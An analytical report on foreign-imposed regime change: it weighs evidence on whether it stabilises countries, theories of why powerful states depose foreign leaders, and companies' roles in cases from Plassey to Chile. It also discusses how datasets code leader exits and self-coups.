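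Matching can make countries alike only in ways that have been measured. Before the CIA joined in, Mosaddeq had lost several important allies and faced a plot by a retired general, and income statistics would not have shown either problem. If foreign governments tend to intervene when they see a ruler weakening, some of the later instability would have occurred without the intervention.

Downes therefore also compared successful regime changes with failed attempts. Foreign governments had targeted the countries in both groups, so whatever led them to intervene should be present in both. The comparison is still imperfect, because attempts are more likely to succeed against weak governments, as O'Rourke found, and weak governments are more likely to face civil war.

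Ray thinks Downes should have left out control variables that are themselves consequences of regime change. If an invasion ruins the economy and the ruined economy leads to civil war, a model that holds the economy constant will understate the damage. This error would usually make regime change look less harmful than it is, whereas the choice of fragile targets makes it look more harmful.

The evidence suggests that regime change probably does not usually stabilise a country. It is less clear how much of the later violence the intervention causes. The raw figure of 40% certainly overstates the effect, but in cases such as Iraq the link is direct enough that the country's existing risk of violence cannot be the main explanation.

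### Germany and Japan

West Germany and Japan are the strongest evidence that foreign-imposed regime change can work. Germany and Japan had been dictatorships that started wars of conquest. After 1945 the occupying powers reformed the institutions of West Germany and Japan, and both countries became stable democracies and close allies of the United States.

Germany and Japan both had the conditions that Monten and Downes consider favourable: industrial economies, low ethnic and linguistic diversity, and experience of elected government. Germany had elected governments in the Weimar Republic, and Japan had them under the party cabinets of the 1920s, so the occupiers were partly rebuilding a system that people still remembered.

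The two mechanisms that Downes describes were also much weaker there. The Allies took millions of German soldiers prisoner, and Japan's forces obeyed the emperor's order to surrender, so soldiers from the defeated armies did not form an insurgency. The new governments and many of their voters then had their own reasons to want an American alliance, because they feared the Soviet Union. A West German chancellor who cooperated with Washington could still win elections, as Konrad Adenauer did four times.

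The occupiers achieved some of this themselves by keeping large forces in place, feeding people and, in Japan, leaving the emperor on the throne as a figurehead. Their success counts against Downes's claim that the downsides are "built into the enterprise itself" and that more skill or resources cannot fully avoid them. In these two countries, interveners with enormous resources avoided most of them. But Monten and Downes's results suggest that the same effort would have achieved much less in a poor and divided country.

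According to *International Security*, the Iraq war killed about 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and cost the United States over $4.5 trillion, including interest and long-term care for veterans. A decade after the invasion, Iraq was barely more democratic than before, based on Freedom House's ratings.

France, Belgium and the Netherlands also became democracies again after the Allies drove out the Germans. The Allies were restoring democratic governments that had ruled until the German invasion, so these successes offer little guidance on creating democracy where it has not existed.

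Countries like Germany and Japan are unlikely to be typical future targets, because rich and well-organised states can usually defend themselves. Outsiders can most easily overthrow poor or weak states, where Monten and Downes found democracy least likely to follow.

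## Why powerful states replace foreign leaders

Weak states are the easiest to overthrow, but they should also be the easiest to bargain with. A ruler who knows that a great power could remove him has good reason to give it what it wants, which would spare the great power a war. *Making Friends Out of Foes*, the Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by the political scientist Melissa Willard-Foster, calls this the central puzzle of foreign-imposed regime change. The puzzle is greater because removing a leader often leads to civil war or a disappointing successor.

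### When a bargain costs more than a removal

In *Toppling Foreign Governments*, Willard-Foster argues that great powers depose a ruler when making him comply would be harder than going to war, and that weakness at home can make a ruler both harder to coerce and easier to overthrow. A ruler with strong domestic opponents has a motive to resist foreign demands, because his opponents could use any concession against him. The same opponents make him easy to overthrow if they are willing to work with the foreign power.

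Willard-Foster analysed 133 regime changes over more than two centuries, including covert operations and invasions. In Libya in 2011, Muammar Qaddafi called for a ceasefire just after the foreign intervention began, but the United States had already decided that ousting him was better than negotiating, and it backed the rebels.

She also applies the theory to Soviet policy in 1956. That October, Soviet leaders flew to Warsaw to stop Władysław Gomułka from becoming head of Poland's Communist Party, while Soviet troops moved towards the city. Gomułka had wide support and promised to keep Poland in the Soviet alliance, so the Soviet leaders accepted him. About two weeks later, Soviet forces crushed the revolution in Hungary and replaced Imre Nagy, who had much less control over his country.

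This contrast fits Willard-Foster's theory, because Moscow bargained with Gomułka, who could keep a promise. But Nagy also went much further, ending one-party rule and announcing that Hungary would leave the alliance, so Soviet security fears could explain the invasion equally well. The timing slightly favours Willard-Foster, since Soviet leaders decided to invade on 31 October, the day before Nagy formally announced the withdrawal.

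### Security, and why states act in secret

Lindsey O'Rourke, who compiled the list of American Cold War operations, thinks that the main motive is security. Rovner and colleagues set out the three aims she distinguishes, each of which accounts for about a third of the American attempts:

- **Offensive:** replacing the government of a current military rival or breaking up its alliances.
- **Preventive:** stopping a state from becoming a threat later.
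- **Hegemonic:** keeping a weaker state in the intervener's own region subordinate.

Great powers have a security motive to target far more governments than they attack. O'Rourke therefore adds two conditions, which are necessary but may not be sufficient. The two governments must have a lasting conflict over policy, and the intervener must see a plausible replacement who shares its preferences and could run the country.

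Her comparison of Albania, Ukraine and Yugoslavia is useful because the United States tried to overthrow communist rule only in the first two. Yugoslavia's ruler, Josip Broz Tito, was also a communist, but he had broken with Stalin in 1948, and Washington soon began sending him aid. If American leaders had mainly wanted to end communism, Tito would have been an obvious target.

O'Rourke argues that policymakers prefer covert action because they believe secrecy "moderately decreases the likelihood that an operation will succeed" but greatly reduces its cost. As a hypothetical example, suppose an open invasion has a 60% chance of success and costs 50 units, while a covert operation has a 40% chance and costs 5. If success is worth 100 units, the invasion has an expected gain of 10 and the covert operation 35. The invasion becomes the better choice only when success is worth more than 225. A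 government might therefore choose the method that is more likely to fail, but act openly when the stakes are very high. Governments may also act openly if covert attempts have already failed, if the public supports intervention, or if there is no time to gather the necessary intelligence.

One reviewer, Ryan Grauer, doubts that security-seeking states should expect much from a new leader. If a country's position in the world shapes its behaviour, the new leader will face the same pressures as the old one. Grauer also asks why the United States kept arming dissidents in communist countries after so many failures.

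O'Rourke agrees that successors face the same pressures, and says that policymakers often fail to see this in advance. She suspects that they persisted for three reasons:

- The United States could afford to fail, since local fighters bore most of the risk.
- Covert action let presidents respond to a threat without sending troops.
- Small operations tended to grow once they had begun.

Barack Obama approved covert aid to Syrian rebels even though intelligence analysts had briefed him on the tactic's low success rate.

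O'Rourke's account of how presidents think is plausible, but it makes "security" a very broad motive. The reviewer Jenna Jordan asks why a state seeking security would spend resources overthrowing governments of little strategic value, the kind that American covert operations most often managed to topple. O'Rourke's answer for the Dominican Republic is that Washington feared a communist government there would inspire other countries to leave the American camp. By that reasoning, almost any unfriendly government could count as a threat, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

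### Spreading an ideology

John Owen gives ideology a larger role. In *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002), he identified 198 cases between 1555 and 2000 in which a state used force to promote institutions in another country. He found that states tend to promote their own kind of institutions and to target unstable, strategically important countries. Many of these cases did not remove a leader, because Owen also counted the use of force to preserve a friendly regime.

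According to *Review Essay on John M. Owen* (Haas, 2012), Owen's later book argues that rulers fear a rival ideology abroad will encourage its followers at home to revolt, and that they expect governments with that ideology to be hostile. Imposing their own system on another country reduces both dangers. For example, when Austria removed the revolutionaries from the government of the Two Sicilies in 1821, it had reason to worry about revolution in its own Italian lands.

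The best evidence for Owen's theory is that forcible regime promotion is concentrated in three periods, 1520 to 1650, 1770 to 1850, and 1917 onwards. Great powers had weak neighbours in the quieter years too, so differences in power cannot explain the gaps. Haas also argues that security-based theories are weakened by the fact that leaders promote regimes most often when they feel insecure. That seems mistaken, because O'Rourke's theory predicts this pattern too. Owen himself argues that insecurity and ideological conflict work together.

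Guatemala is a difficult case for Owen. In 1954 the United States, a democracy, overthrew an elected government there and helped a military regime into power. Owen could reply that Guatemala's officers were ideological allies because they opposed communism, but this would give up much of the claim that states promote their own institutions. Strategic incentives evidently overrode ideology in Yugoslavia, but Haas notes that Owen does not say how strong they must be to do so.

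### Compliance rather than democracy

In *Intervention and Democracy* (2006), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and George Downs explain why a democracy might prefer to install a dictator. An elected leader who intervenes abroad has to satisfy voters at home, who want the target country to change its policy. If the target becomes a democracy, its new leader must satisfy voters too, and they may want the opposite. A dictator needs the support of only a small group, so foreign aid can buy his cooperation more cheaply.

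Dan Reiter's article for E-International Relations cites their study as evidence that democracy imposed from outside is not especially likely to survive. An earlier study by three of the researchers behind *Commercial Imperialism?* (Berger, Easterly and colleagues, 2013) found that interventions by both the CIA and the Soviet KGB made countries less democratic. This makes sense if both superpowers mainly wanted obedience.

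The democracies that the United States built in West Germany and Japan are the best counterexamples to Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's theory. The theory can still explain them, because many voters there already wanted an American alliance. It is therefore most useful where the public in the intervening country and the public in the target country disagree.

### Do interveners want markets?

Berger and colleagues tested whether American influence brought American companies more business. They followed 166 countries from 1947 to 1989 and marked each year when the CIA had installed the country's leader or was secretly helping to keep that leader in power. They marked Chile from 1964 to 1970, under Eduardo Frei, and from 1973 to 1988, under Augusto Pinochet, but not in 1971 and 1972, when Salvador Allende governed. They never marked Angola, because the rebels the CIA supported did not win power.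 Fifty-one countries had at least one marked year.

The researchers then compared each country's imports from the United States in years marked as under CIA influence with those in other years, controlling for worldwide changes, income, trade costs and several other factors. They report that these imports, as a share of the economy, were about 29% higher in the marked years. An exact conversion of their logarithmic estimate gives 34%, with a margin of error from about 8% to 66%. Total imports did not rise, so American goods replaced goods from other countries. Exports to the United States did not rise either.

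Several further results suggest that foreign governments were buying American goods for political reasons:

- **Government spending:** the estimated increase was about 10% where the government's share of the economy was 8%, and 37% where it was 28%.
- **Type of goods:** the increase was greatest in industries where American producers were relatively uncompetitive. Cheaper trade would have favoured their strongest industries.
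- **Other Western countries:** they did not sell more, as we would expect if the new rulers had simply been pro-Western.
- **Aid:** official American aid and loans explained at most 16% of the increase, although the researchers could not measure secret payments.

*CIA Interventions, Tariff Changes, and Trade During the Cold War* (Ćorić, 2016) repeated the test with different data and confirmed most of the results. But it found that tariff changes unrelated to the CIA could also explain the rise in imports, so the link with American influence is less certain than the original article suggests.

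Even if CIA interventions increased American exports, that may not have been their purpose. A government that removes a leader out of fear of communism can still press his successor to buy American goods. Berger and colleagues think the motive was mainly ideological, and found no clear sign that countries' purchases from the United States had fallen before the CIA installed a new leader. Their study does not settle whether particular companies lobbied for an intervention to protect their property.

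### Which evidence separates the theories

| Finding | Theories it supports | Theory it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| The United States left Tito in power | Security | Ideology |
| The United States replaced Guatemala's elected government with a military regime | Compliance, security | Ideology, if states promote their own institutions |
| Forcible promotion is concentrated in three periods | Ideology | Security, if it depends only on relative power |
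| Imports rose from the United States but not from other Western countries | Compliance, economic motives | Ideology |
| Targets are often unstable | All of them | None |

One of the most consistent findings is that target countries tend to be unstable, but this is little help in choosing between the theories because it fits all three. A divided country offers an intervening state the willing opposition in Willard-Foster's theory, the plausible replacement in O'Rourke's and the ideological allies in Owen's.

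### The reasons given for removing Maduro

American officials gave several reasons for seizing Maduro in January 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the aim was to bring an indicted criminal to justice, while Energy Secretary Chris Wright talked about controlling sales of Venezuelan oil, according to the University of Rochester. Brookings' *Just one head of the hydra?* reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio wanted to end Venezuela's economic support for Cuba, and that Trump's adviser Stephen Miller wanted to make it easier to deport Venezuelans. Goemans thought different officials might be pursuing different goals, including regional dominance.

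The drug charges are the least convincing motive. Two months before the raid, Downes and O'Rourke pointed out in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that only about 8% of the cocaine bound for the United States passed through Venezuela. They also warned that destabilising it could drive more people to leave. Elliott Abrams, Trump's former envoy for Venezuela, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Topple Maduro* that the United States could not end either the drug trade or mass migration while Maduro's regime survived. But his argument supports removing the whole regime, and the raid left almost all of it in place.

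Oil was clearly important to Trump, but it does not explain why he chose force. In a deal that the two governments discussed in the summer of 2025, Maduro had offered to:

- open all of Venezuela's oil and gold projects to American companies;
- send the United States the oil that was going to China;
- cut contracts with Chinese, Iranian and Russian firms.

Downes and O'Rourke called this arguably the most generous offer from an adversary in decades and urged Washington to resume talks. The offer is also the best counterexample to Willard-Foster's theory, because Maduro made large concessions despite being unpopular at home. Her theory could still apply if American officials doubted that he would keep his word.

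Downes and O'Rourke also warned that threats of force have removed leaders only in tiny states, and that Venezuela's many armed groups might fight on after an invasion. They did not consider a quick raid to capture Maduro, and they overestimated how hard he would be to remove. Their warnings about what happens after a regime falls remain largely untested because Venezuela's regime did not fall.

The desire for compliance best explains what the United States did next. Trump passed over the popular opposition leader María Corina Machado, worked through Delcy Rodríguez, threatened further force if she disobeyed, and said that elections would not come soon. Goemans noted that officials had not claimed to be restoring democracy. An article in Foreign Affairs described it as odd that Washington had let Maduro's coercive apparatus endure. A September 2026 opinion piece listed by Defense Priorities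 said in its title that the United States gets Venezuela's oil but Venezuelans don't get democracy.

Maduro had offered to comply too, but perhaps Rodríguez's cooperation was worth a raid because the raid made American threats more believable and officials expected her to keep promises that he might have broken. The mixture of motives may also have mattered, because removing Maduro promised something to every group of officials. His offer would have satisfied those who wanted oil, but it did much less for those who wanted to weaken Cuba, deport Venezuelans or put him on trial.

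## Companies that helped to remove national leaders

A state can send its army to remove a foreign ruler, but few companies have an army. Companies have helped to remove leaders by fighting with their own troops, paying for other people's troops, or lobbying a government to act. The four cases below are ordered from the largest company role to the smallest, starting with the East India Company's war in Bengal in 1757 and ending with the money that the telephone company ITT offered in Chile in 1970. Goemans and colleagues coded only one of these exits themselves, that of Chile's president, Salvador Allende, which they classed as irregular. This report codes the others using their published rules.

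### Plassey, 1757

The East India Company was an English trading company with a royal charter, forts and soldiers. Much of its trade was in Bengal, nominally a province of the Mughal empire, where a governor called the nawab ruled almost independently. In June 1756 the nawab, Siraj ud-Daulah, captured the Company's base at Calcutta. He objected that the Company had strengthened its fortifications without permission and abused its exemption from customs duties.

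The Company wanted Calcutta back, compensation for its losses, secure trading rights and the French out of Bengal. Its commander, Robert Clive, retook Calcutta in January 1757 and captured the main French post in March. By then some of the nawab's officers and bankers were plotting against him. The Company made a secret treaty with one of the officers, Mir Jafar, promising to help him become nawab in return for 10 million rupees and further payments to its troops and the people of Calcutta.

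On 23 June Clive met the nawab's army near the village of Plassey. He had about 3,000 men against perhaps 50,000, but Mir Jafar commanded a large part of the nawab's army and kept it out of the fighting. The nawab fled, Clive installed Mir Jafar in his place within days, and Mir Jafar's son had the deposed nawab killed. The Company gained money and land rights around Calcutta, and Clive himself received £234,000. The Company replaced Mir Jafar three years later.

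Archigos excludes Siraj ud-Daulah because it begins in 1875 and covers only independent states. To apply its rules to him, coders would have to decide whether a company can count as "another state". His exit could also be coded as irregular, because the nawab's own general decided the battle by betraying him. Historians disagree about whether the Company created the conspiracy or joined one that Bengalis had already begun.

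Foreign-imposed is the better code for the removal of the nawab of Bengal in 1757. The East India Company's charter let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers, a British army regiment fought beside its troops at Plassey, and Clive put the new ruler on the throne. But the code alone would lead readers to think that the British government had removed the nawab, when ministers in London did not hear of the battle until months later. A modern company with soldiers but no such charter would be closer to Bob Denard's mercenaries in Comoros, whose overthrow of Ali Soilih fits only the residual code.

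### Honduras, 1911

Samuel Zemurray was an American banana trader with plantations in northern Honduras. His business, soon to be called the Cuyamel Fruit Company, depended on importing equipment duty-free. President Miguel Dávila's government was negotiating a loan from the American bank J. P. Morgan that would have let the bankers' agents supervise Honduran customs. Zemurray expected them to end his exemptions, so he backed Manuel Bonilla, an exiled former president.

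Zemurray bought Bonilla a former US navy yacht and paid for weapons. Mercenaries from New Orleans joined the expedition. According to the University of Central Arkansas' *Honduras (1902-present)*, the Honduran Congress declared martial law on 20 January 1911, the rebels took the port of La Ceiba on 25 January, and three days later Dávila asked the United States to intervene. President William Taft offered to arrange talks instead, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire on 8 February, after about 1,000 people had died. An American envoy, Thomas Dawson, then led negotiations aboard the US warship Tacoma.

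The two sides settled on Francisco Bertrand as provisional president, and Dávila resigned in March. Bonilla won the election later that year. His government gave Zemurray land and tax exemptions and repaid what he had spent on the revolt.

Zemurray acted against his own government's policy. The State Department had promoted the Morgan loan, and American officials had tried to stop the expedition from leaving New Orleans. A company and its home state therefore do not always want the same thing.

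Dávila's exit is better coded as irregular than as regular. He resigned under a negotiated settlement, but only after an armed revolt had taken much of the north coast, and the rebels would probably have kept fighting if he had refused. American mediation does not make the exit foreign-imposed.

If the detailed codes covered exits before 1919, the best code for this one would be removal by rebels, with foreign support if a private businessman's money counts. Bonilla's entry in 1912 followed an election, so it is best coded as regular, and the data would not distinguish him from any other elected president.

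### Guatemala, 1954

United Fruit, an American banana company, was the biggest private landowner in Guatemala. It also controlled almost all of the country's shipping ports and most of its railways, according to *Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011). In June 1952 President Jacobo Árbenz's government passed a land reform, under which it took 234,000 acres from the company in February 1953 and another 173,000 over the following year. The government offered compensation based on the value United Fruit had declared for tax, but the company demanded far more.

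United Fruit wanted its land back and a government that would leave it alone. It contributed mainly publicity and lobbying, which claimed that Guatemala was turning communist. It also had unusually good access to officials. Dube and colleagues report that Allen Dulles, the CIA director, had sat on the company's board, and that Thomas Cabot had been both its chief executive and a State Department official. Cabot's brother was the department's senior official for Latin America while the CIA was planning the coup.

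The CIA chose Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled officer, to lead an invasion and promised to support him as provisional president, according to UMBC's *Topic Background*. He crossed from Honduras in June 1954 with about 150 men and soon met strong resistance. The CIA then jammed Guatemalan radio, broadcast false reports of an advancing rebel army and sent aircraft to strafe the capital, according to the historian Douglas Kraft, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2004). Árbenz's officers lost their nerve and pressed him to resign, which he did on 27 June.

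Árbenz's exit is irregular, and the detailed code that fits best is removal by the military with foreign support. A coder could instead choose removal by rebels with foreign support, but Castillo Armas's men were not winning, and Árbenz gave up because his own army would no longer defend him. The foreign supporter is the United States in both codes.

Castillo Armas returned United Fruit's land, but the company gained less than it had hoped because the US Justice Department sued it for monopolising the banana trade within days of Árbenz's resignation. United Fruit later had to give up part of its business.

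### Bananas or communism?

Historians have argued for decades about whether the United States acted for United Fruit or out of fear of communism. Fleming's *The Guatemalan Coup of 1954* sets the question as an exercise for high school pupils. *Bitter Fruit*, by Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer, makes the best-known case for the company's influence. The College of Wooster's *Contextual Essay* also objects to treating the coup only as a Cold War episode. Piero Gleijeses argued in *Shattered Hope* that Washington would have turned against Árbenz even without United Fruit, because he was close to Guatemala's communists and they had helped to design his land reform.

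The company's ties to officials show that it had access to them, but not that it influenced their decisions. The timing is more informative. On 18 August 1952, the CIA's director approved a first plan to overthrow Árbenz, then halted it in October after signs of a leak. Farm workers filed the first big claim for United Fruit's land only that December. The plan therefore cannot have been revenge for taking the company's land, although the company had good reason to fear the new law.

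Árbenz also had enemies whose opposition had little to do with United Fruit. *Counterrevolutionary Friends* (Moulton, 2019) describes how Caribbean dictators and Guatemalan exiles worked against the country's reformist governments between 1945 and 1950. Castillo Armas attacked a military base in Guatemala City with about 70 men late in 1950, before Árbenz took office. The lawsuit against United Fruit also supports the Cold War explanation, since a government acting on the company's behalf would probably not have sued it as soon as Árbenz was removed.

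Fear of communism therefore seems to better explain why President Eisenhower approved the operation. But the two explanations are hard to separate completely, because United Fruit's lobbying worked by feeding that fear. Without the lobbying, some officials might have seen the redistribution of unused land as an ordinary reform.

### Chile, 1970–73

Salvador Allende, a socialist who planned to nationalise major industries, came first in Chile's presidential election on 4 September 1970. He did not win a majority, so Congress had to choose the president on 24 October. ITT owned most of Chile's telephone company and wanted to keep it. The American copper companies had more to lose. Dube and colleagues estimate that the assets Chile later took were worth two-thirds of Anaconda's stock-market value, but only about 4% of ITT's.

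Before the election, ITT passed at least $350,000 to Allende's conservative opponent, Jorge Alessandri, and the CIA advised it on how to do so. In September ITT offered up to $1 million to help keep Allende out of office, but the US government did not accept. Allende had not yet taken office, although Dube and colleagues describe this as an offer to overthrow his government. John McCone, a former CIA director on ITT's board, served as a go-between. In 1978 the CIA's dealings with ITT were still sensitive enough that Raymond Warren, head of the agency's Latin America division, sent his superiors a summary of them.

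The US government was already trying to stop Allende. One plan was to persuade Chile's Congress to elect Alessandri, who would resign at once and open the way to a new election. President Nixon also ordered the CIA to bring about a military coup. On 22 October its officers passed three submachine guns to Chilean plotters, and later that day would-be kidnappers fatally wounded the army's commander, General René Schneider, who opposed any coup. According to testimony to the Church Committee, a US Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, the kidnappers were a different group from the one with the CIA's guns. Chile's Congress elected Allende on 24 October.

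The army overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, and he shot himself in the presidential palace. His exit counts as irregular despite the suicide, presumably because the coup had already ended his rule.

It is much less clear how far the United States caused the coup. The Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile 1963-1973* (1975) found no evidence of direct covert American involvement, but it found that the CIA had spent $8 million in the three years before the coup, mostly on opposition parties and media, and had stayed in contact with officers who were plotting. Some of the money went to private groups that supported strikers. In at least one case, a small amount reached the strikers themselves, against the CIA's rules.

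Critics thought the committee had been too lenient. The Harvard Crimson's *Coverup in The Senate* (1975) accused it of "half-truths and omissions" and put more weight on the hundreds of thousands of dollars that American companies had given to Allende's opponents, including support for a truckers' strike. The criticism has some merit, because the committee depended heavily on the agencies' own files and witnesses and acknowledged that it was still receiving new information about multinational companies' role.

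The best evidence that the United States influenced the coup itself is the committee's observation that Chilean officers believed their actions depended partly on Washington's attitude. Officers who knew that the United States had wanted a coup in 1970 could expect Washington to welcome one. They also had their own reasons to act, including soaring inflation and an August 1973 resolution by the lower house of Congress that accused the government of breaking the constitution, and they did not need American weapons. American policy probably made the coup more likely, but the evidence does not show that it was necessary.

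ITT contributed even less. The candidate it backed lost, the US government did not take the million dollars it offered, and the coup came three years later. ITT still benefited, because the military government agreed to compensate it for the telephone company.

Allende's exit should get the detailed code for removal by the military. The foreign-support marker is defensible because the CIA's campaign was so large, although its money went mainly to politicians and newspapers rather than soldiers. ITT's money alone would not justify the marker.

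### Stock prices and secret coup plans

Dube and colleagues tested whether investors expected companies to profit from coups and whether investors learned of secret plans in advance. A company's share price should rise as soon as officials approve a coup that could restore its property, but only if word of the plan leaks to investors.

The researchers looked for CIA attempts to change a government that had taken property from companies with publicly traded shares, and for which planning documents were available. Five countries qualified: Iran, Guatemala, Congo, Cuba and Chile. The documents gave them 22 dates on which officials secretly approved, funded or cancelled an operation, or, in one case, on which a deposed leader was secretly killed. They then estimated this equation for each company's daily share returns:

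Rₜ = Xₜβ + γEₜ + ε

Rₜ is the return on day t, and Xₜ contains four measures of wider stock-market movements. For a few days after each secret decision, Eₜ is the company's exposure, which is the value of its expropriated assets divided by its stock-market value, with a negative sign for cancellations. On all other days, Eₜ is zero. The coefficient γ is the extra daily return for a company whose expropriated assets were worth as much as its stock-market value, so four times γ is its extra return over four days.

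Across the five countries, that return averaged 9.4% over four days and 13.4% over sixteen. Most companies had lost much less than their full value, so their shares rose by only about 1.6% over four days.

| Country | Extra return over four days if fully expropriated | Implied return for the main company |
|---|---|---|
| Congo | 22.7% | 7.6% (Union Minière) |
| Guatemala | 16.5% | 2.4% (United Fruit) |
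| Iran | 7.4% | 2.3% (Anglo-Iranian Oil Company) |
| Chile | 1.7%, possibly due to chance | – |
| Cuba | −1.4%, possibly due to chance | – |

Several checks support the idea that information leaked. Shares in similar companies that had not lost property showed no such rise, and neither did the stock market as a whole. The effect disappeared when the researchers moved the dates forwards or backwards by 5 to 40 days. It was slightly larger, at 12.5%, when they excluded every day on which the New York Times mentioned the country and its leader. When officials called off an operation, the shares of a fully exposed company fell by 11.7% within four days.

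With only 22 dates, a few large returns could still produce a high average by chance, so the researchers also counted how many decisions were followed by returns above the usual median. There were 18, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 tries.

The result is most reliable for Guatemala. For Iran, officials gave three approvals within about three weeks. When the comparison is with the days around each decision, the estimate falls to 3.6%, which could be chance. The estimate for Congo also becomes uncertain after controlling for public news. Newspapers had reported so much about the planned invasion of Cuba that investors may have learned little from the secret approvals.

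A simpler explanation for Chile's weak result may be that investors had little to react to. Dube and colleagues count three grants by the 40 Committee, the White House group that approved covert action, as money for overthrowing Allende. The Senate's Church Committee describes the same spending mainly as support for opposition parties, media and private groups. If the Church Committee was right, the decisions to approve these grants barely changed the odds of a coup.

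The study also estimates the total value of each coup by combining the returns after secret decisions with the return on the new government's first day. For Guatemala, the extra return after each decision was about 20% over thirteen days. There were two more approvals than cancellations, and the first day of Castillo Armas's government added 22.7%:

1.201² × 1.227 − 1 ≈ 77%

Investors valued the coup at about 77% of the value of the expropriated property, compared with 14% for Chile. United Fruit had lost about $78 million, so its shareholders gained roughly $60 million, though with a wide margin of error. In the four countries where the coup succeeded, around three-quarters of the gain came before the coup, so a study of share prices on the day of a coup would miss most of it.

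United Fruit's shares appear to have dropped under the first junta after Árbenz fell, because its members did not support returning the land, and rose once Castillo Armas took over. The company needed a friendly successor, and the way a leader leaves office is a poor guide to whether the next one will be friendly.

Some companies did not get all their property back after a successful coup, although Dube and colleagues write that companies always did. Chile's military rulers kept the big copper mines in state hands and paid compensation, and after Mosaddeq's fall the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company had to share Iran's oil with American and other firms. The companies still profited, but partly through settlements worth less than what they had lost.

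These profits gave companies a strong reason to lobby for coups, but they are not evidence that lobbying worked. A coup launched purely out of fear of communism would have raised United Fruit's share price just as much. The study also covers only governments that had taken foreign property, so it cannot show whether such seizures made a coup more likely.

It also does not identify who bought the shares. Slate suspected "one of the Dulleses, Cabots, or others in the know", but friends of officials or alert brokers could also have moved the price. The slow rise over two weeks suggests that the news spread gradually.

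### What a sponsor field would record

None of the codes in the table would tell a researcher that a company was involved.

| Leader removed | Best code | Company or owner | What it supplied | Did those who removed the leader use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siraj ud-Daulah, Bengal, 1757 | Foreign-imposed | East India Company | Troops and a treaty with the successor | Yes |
| Dávila, Honduras, 1911 | Irregular | Samuel Zemurray | A ship, weapons and money | Yes |
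| Árbenz, Guatemala, 1954 | Irregular, military with foreign support | United Fruit | Lobbying and publicity | Only indirectly, through US policy |
| Allende, Chile, 1973 | Irregular, military | ITT | Money for a rival candidate and an unused offer in 1970 | No good evidence |

To record a company's role, a dataset would need a field that allows several sponsors for one exit and shows whether each one fought, paid or lobbied. Adding "company" to the list of those who can remove a leader would not be enough, because in three of the four cases someone else used the force. The Cline Center records what type of group initiated each coup and what happened to the deposed leader, but the initiator and the sponsor can be different. In Guatemala, Castillo Armas led the invasion, the CIA paid for it, and United Fruit lobbied for it.

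It would also need a minimum standard for counting a company as a sponsor, because large companies lobby governments all the time. If every complaint about a foreign leader counted, almost any removal could have a corporate sponsor. Coders could require evidence that the company sought the leader's removal and supplied something specific towards it. They should record separately whether anyone used what the company supplied, or ITT's offer would look as important as Zemurray's ship. A later profit should not count as evidence of sponsorship, because companies can benefit from coups they had no part in.

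Finally, each entry would need a date and a rating for the strength of its evidence. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1952-1954, Guatemala* acknowledges that an official volume published in 1983 left out the CIA's role in Árbenz's fall, and that the historian who compiled it knew it was "incomplete and flawed". Company involvement will probably take even longer to establish, because governments eventually declassify many of their files, while companies have no general duty to publish theirs. A blank sponsor field should therefore mean only that nobody has found a sponsor.

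## Self-coups and other power grabs without an exit

Some seizures of power involve no exit. In a self-coup, a leader already in office illegally extends their power. For example, a president who sends troops to close parliament and then stays in office keeps the same row in Archigos, with the same entry code. The paired test for a change of ruling group also misses self-coups, because no leader leaves or enters office.

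A leader's exit often doesn't reveal an earlier power grab. François Duvalier of Haiti amended the constitution in 1961 so that he could run again, and declared himself president for life in 1964. He died in office in 1971, which Archigos records as a natural death. Marshall and Marshall's coup codebook separately lists rulers who subverted their own constitutions, including Jomo Kenyatta of Kenya, Léopold Senghor of Senegal and Kenneth Kaunda of Zambia. Kenyatta died in office, Senghor retired and Kaunda lost an election. Under the published rules, these exits are natural or regular.

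A successful self-coup makes this more likely, because it lets a leader rewrite the rules that decide whether the later exit is regular.

The codes below for Peru, Tunisia, South Korea and Angola apply the published rules and are not official Archigos codes.

### Fujimori in Peru

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in July 1990 after winning a free election. On 5 April 1992 he closed Congress and suspended the constitution, ending twelve years of civilian democracy. Mauceri's *State Reform, Coalitions, and the Neoliberal Autogolpe in Peru* lists the reasons Fujimori gave: a growing Maoist insurgency, corrupt parties and a Congress that obstructed his economic programme. The armed forces and much of the public backed him. Fujimori promised not to use the coup to arrange his re-election, but he soon did.

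| Date | Event | Change in Fujimori's row |
|---|---|---|
| July 1990 | Takes office after an election | Row begins with a regular entry |
| April 1992 | Closes Congress and suspends the constitution | None |
| 1993 | A new constitution allows a second consecutive term | None |
| April 1995 | Wins re-election | None |
| 1996 | His supporters in Congress pass a law that lets him run a third time | None |
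| May 2000 | Wins a run-off that his opponent boycotts | None |
| November 2000 | Goes to Japan and resigns; Congress removes him | Row ends with a regular exit |

Fujimori's government collapsed in September 2000, after a video showed his intelligence chief bribing a congressman. *The Fujimori Legacy* (Carrión 2006) describes the end as a sudden resignation, but according to Wikipedia's *Alberto Fujimori*, Congress rejected the resignation and removed him from office.

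Fujimori's exit is better coded as regular, whether he resigned or Congress removed him. His opponents had just won control of Congress, which had the constitutional power to declare the presidency vacant, and no soldiers were threatening him. The exit could be called irregular because he had fled the country and was hardly retiring by choice. But Santander Joo and Domínguez Avila (2019) offer some support for the regular code in *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government*, where they argue that the authoritarian regime's own electoral and institutional rules contributed to the change.

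The row therefore describes a president who took office by the rules and left by them ten years later. The only unusual value is his fate, exile, which is rare after a regular exit.

### Tunisia, 2021

Tunisia's 2014 constitution divided executive power between an elected president, who commanded the armed forces and led on foreign policy, and a prime minister, who answered to parliament and ran most domestic affairs. On 25 July 2021 President Kais Saied dismissed Prime Minister Hichem Mechichi, suspended parliament and took over the government. He cited an emergency clause in the constitution, but the clause required parliament to stay in session.

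If the president was Tunisia's effective leader, the data show no change that day, and Saied's row, which began in October 2019, continues. If the prime minister was the effective leader, Mechichi had an irregular exit, because the president could not lawfully dismiss him without a vote in parliament. The detailed code would be removal by other government actors. Saied's entry would then also be irregular, and the paired test would indicate a new ruling group.

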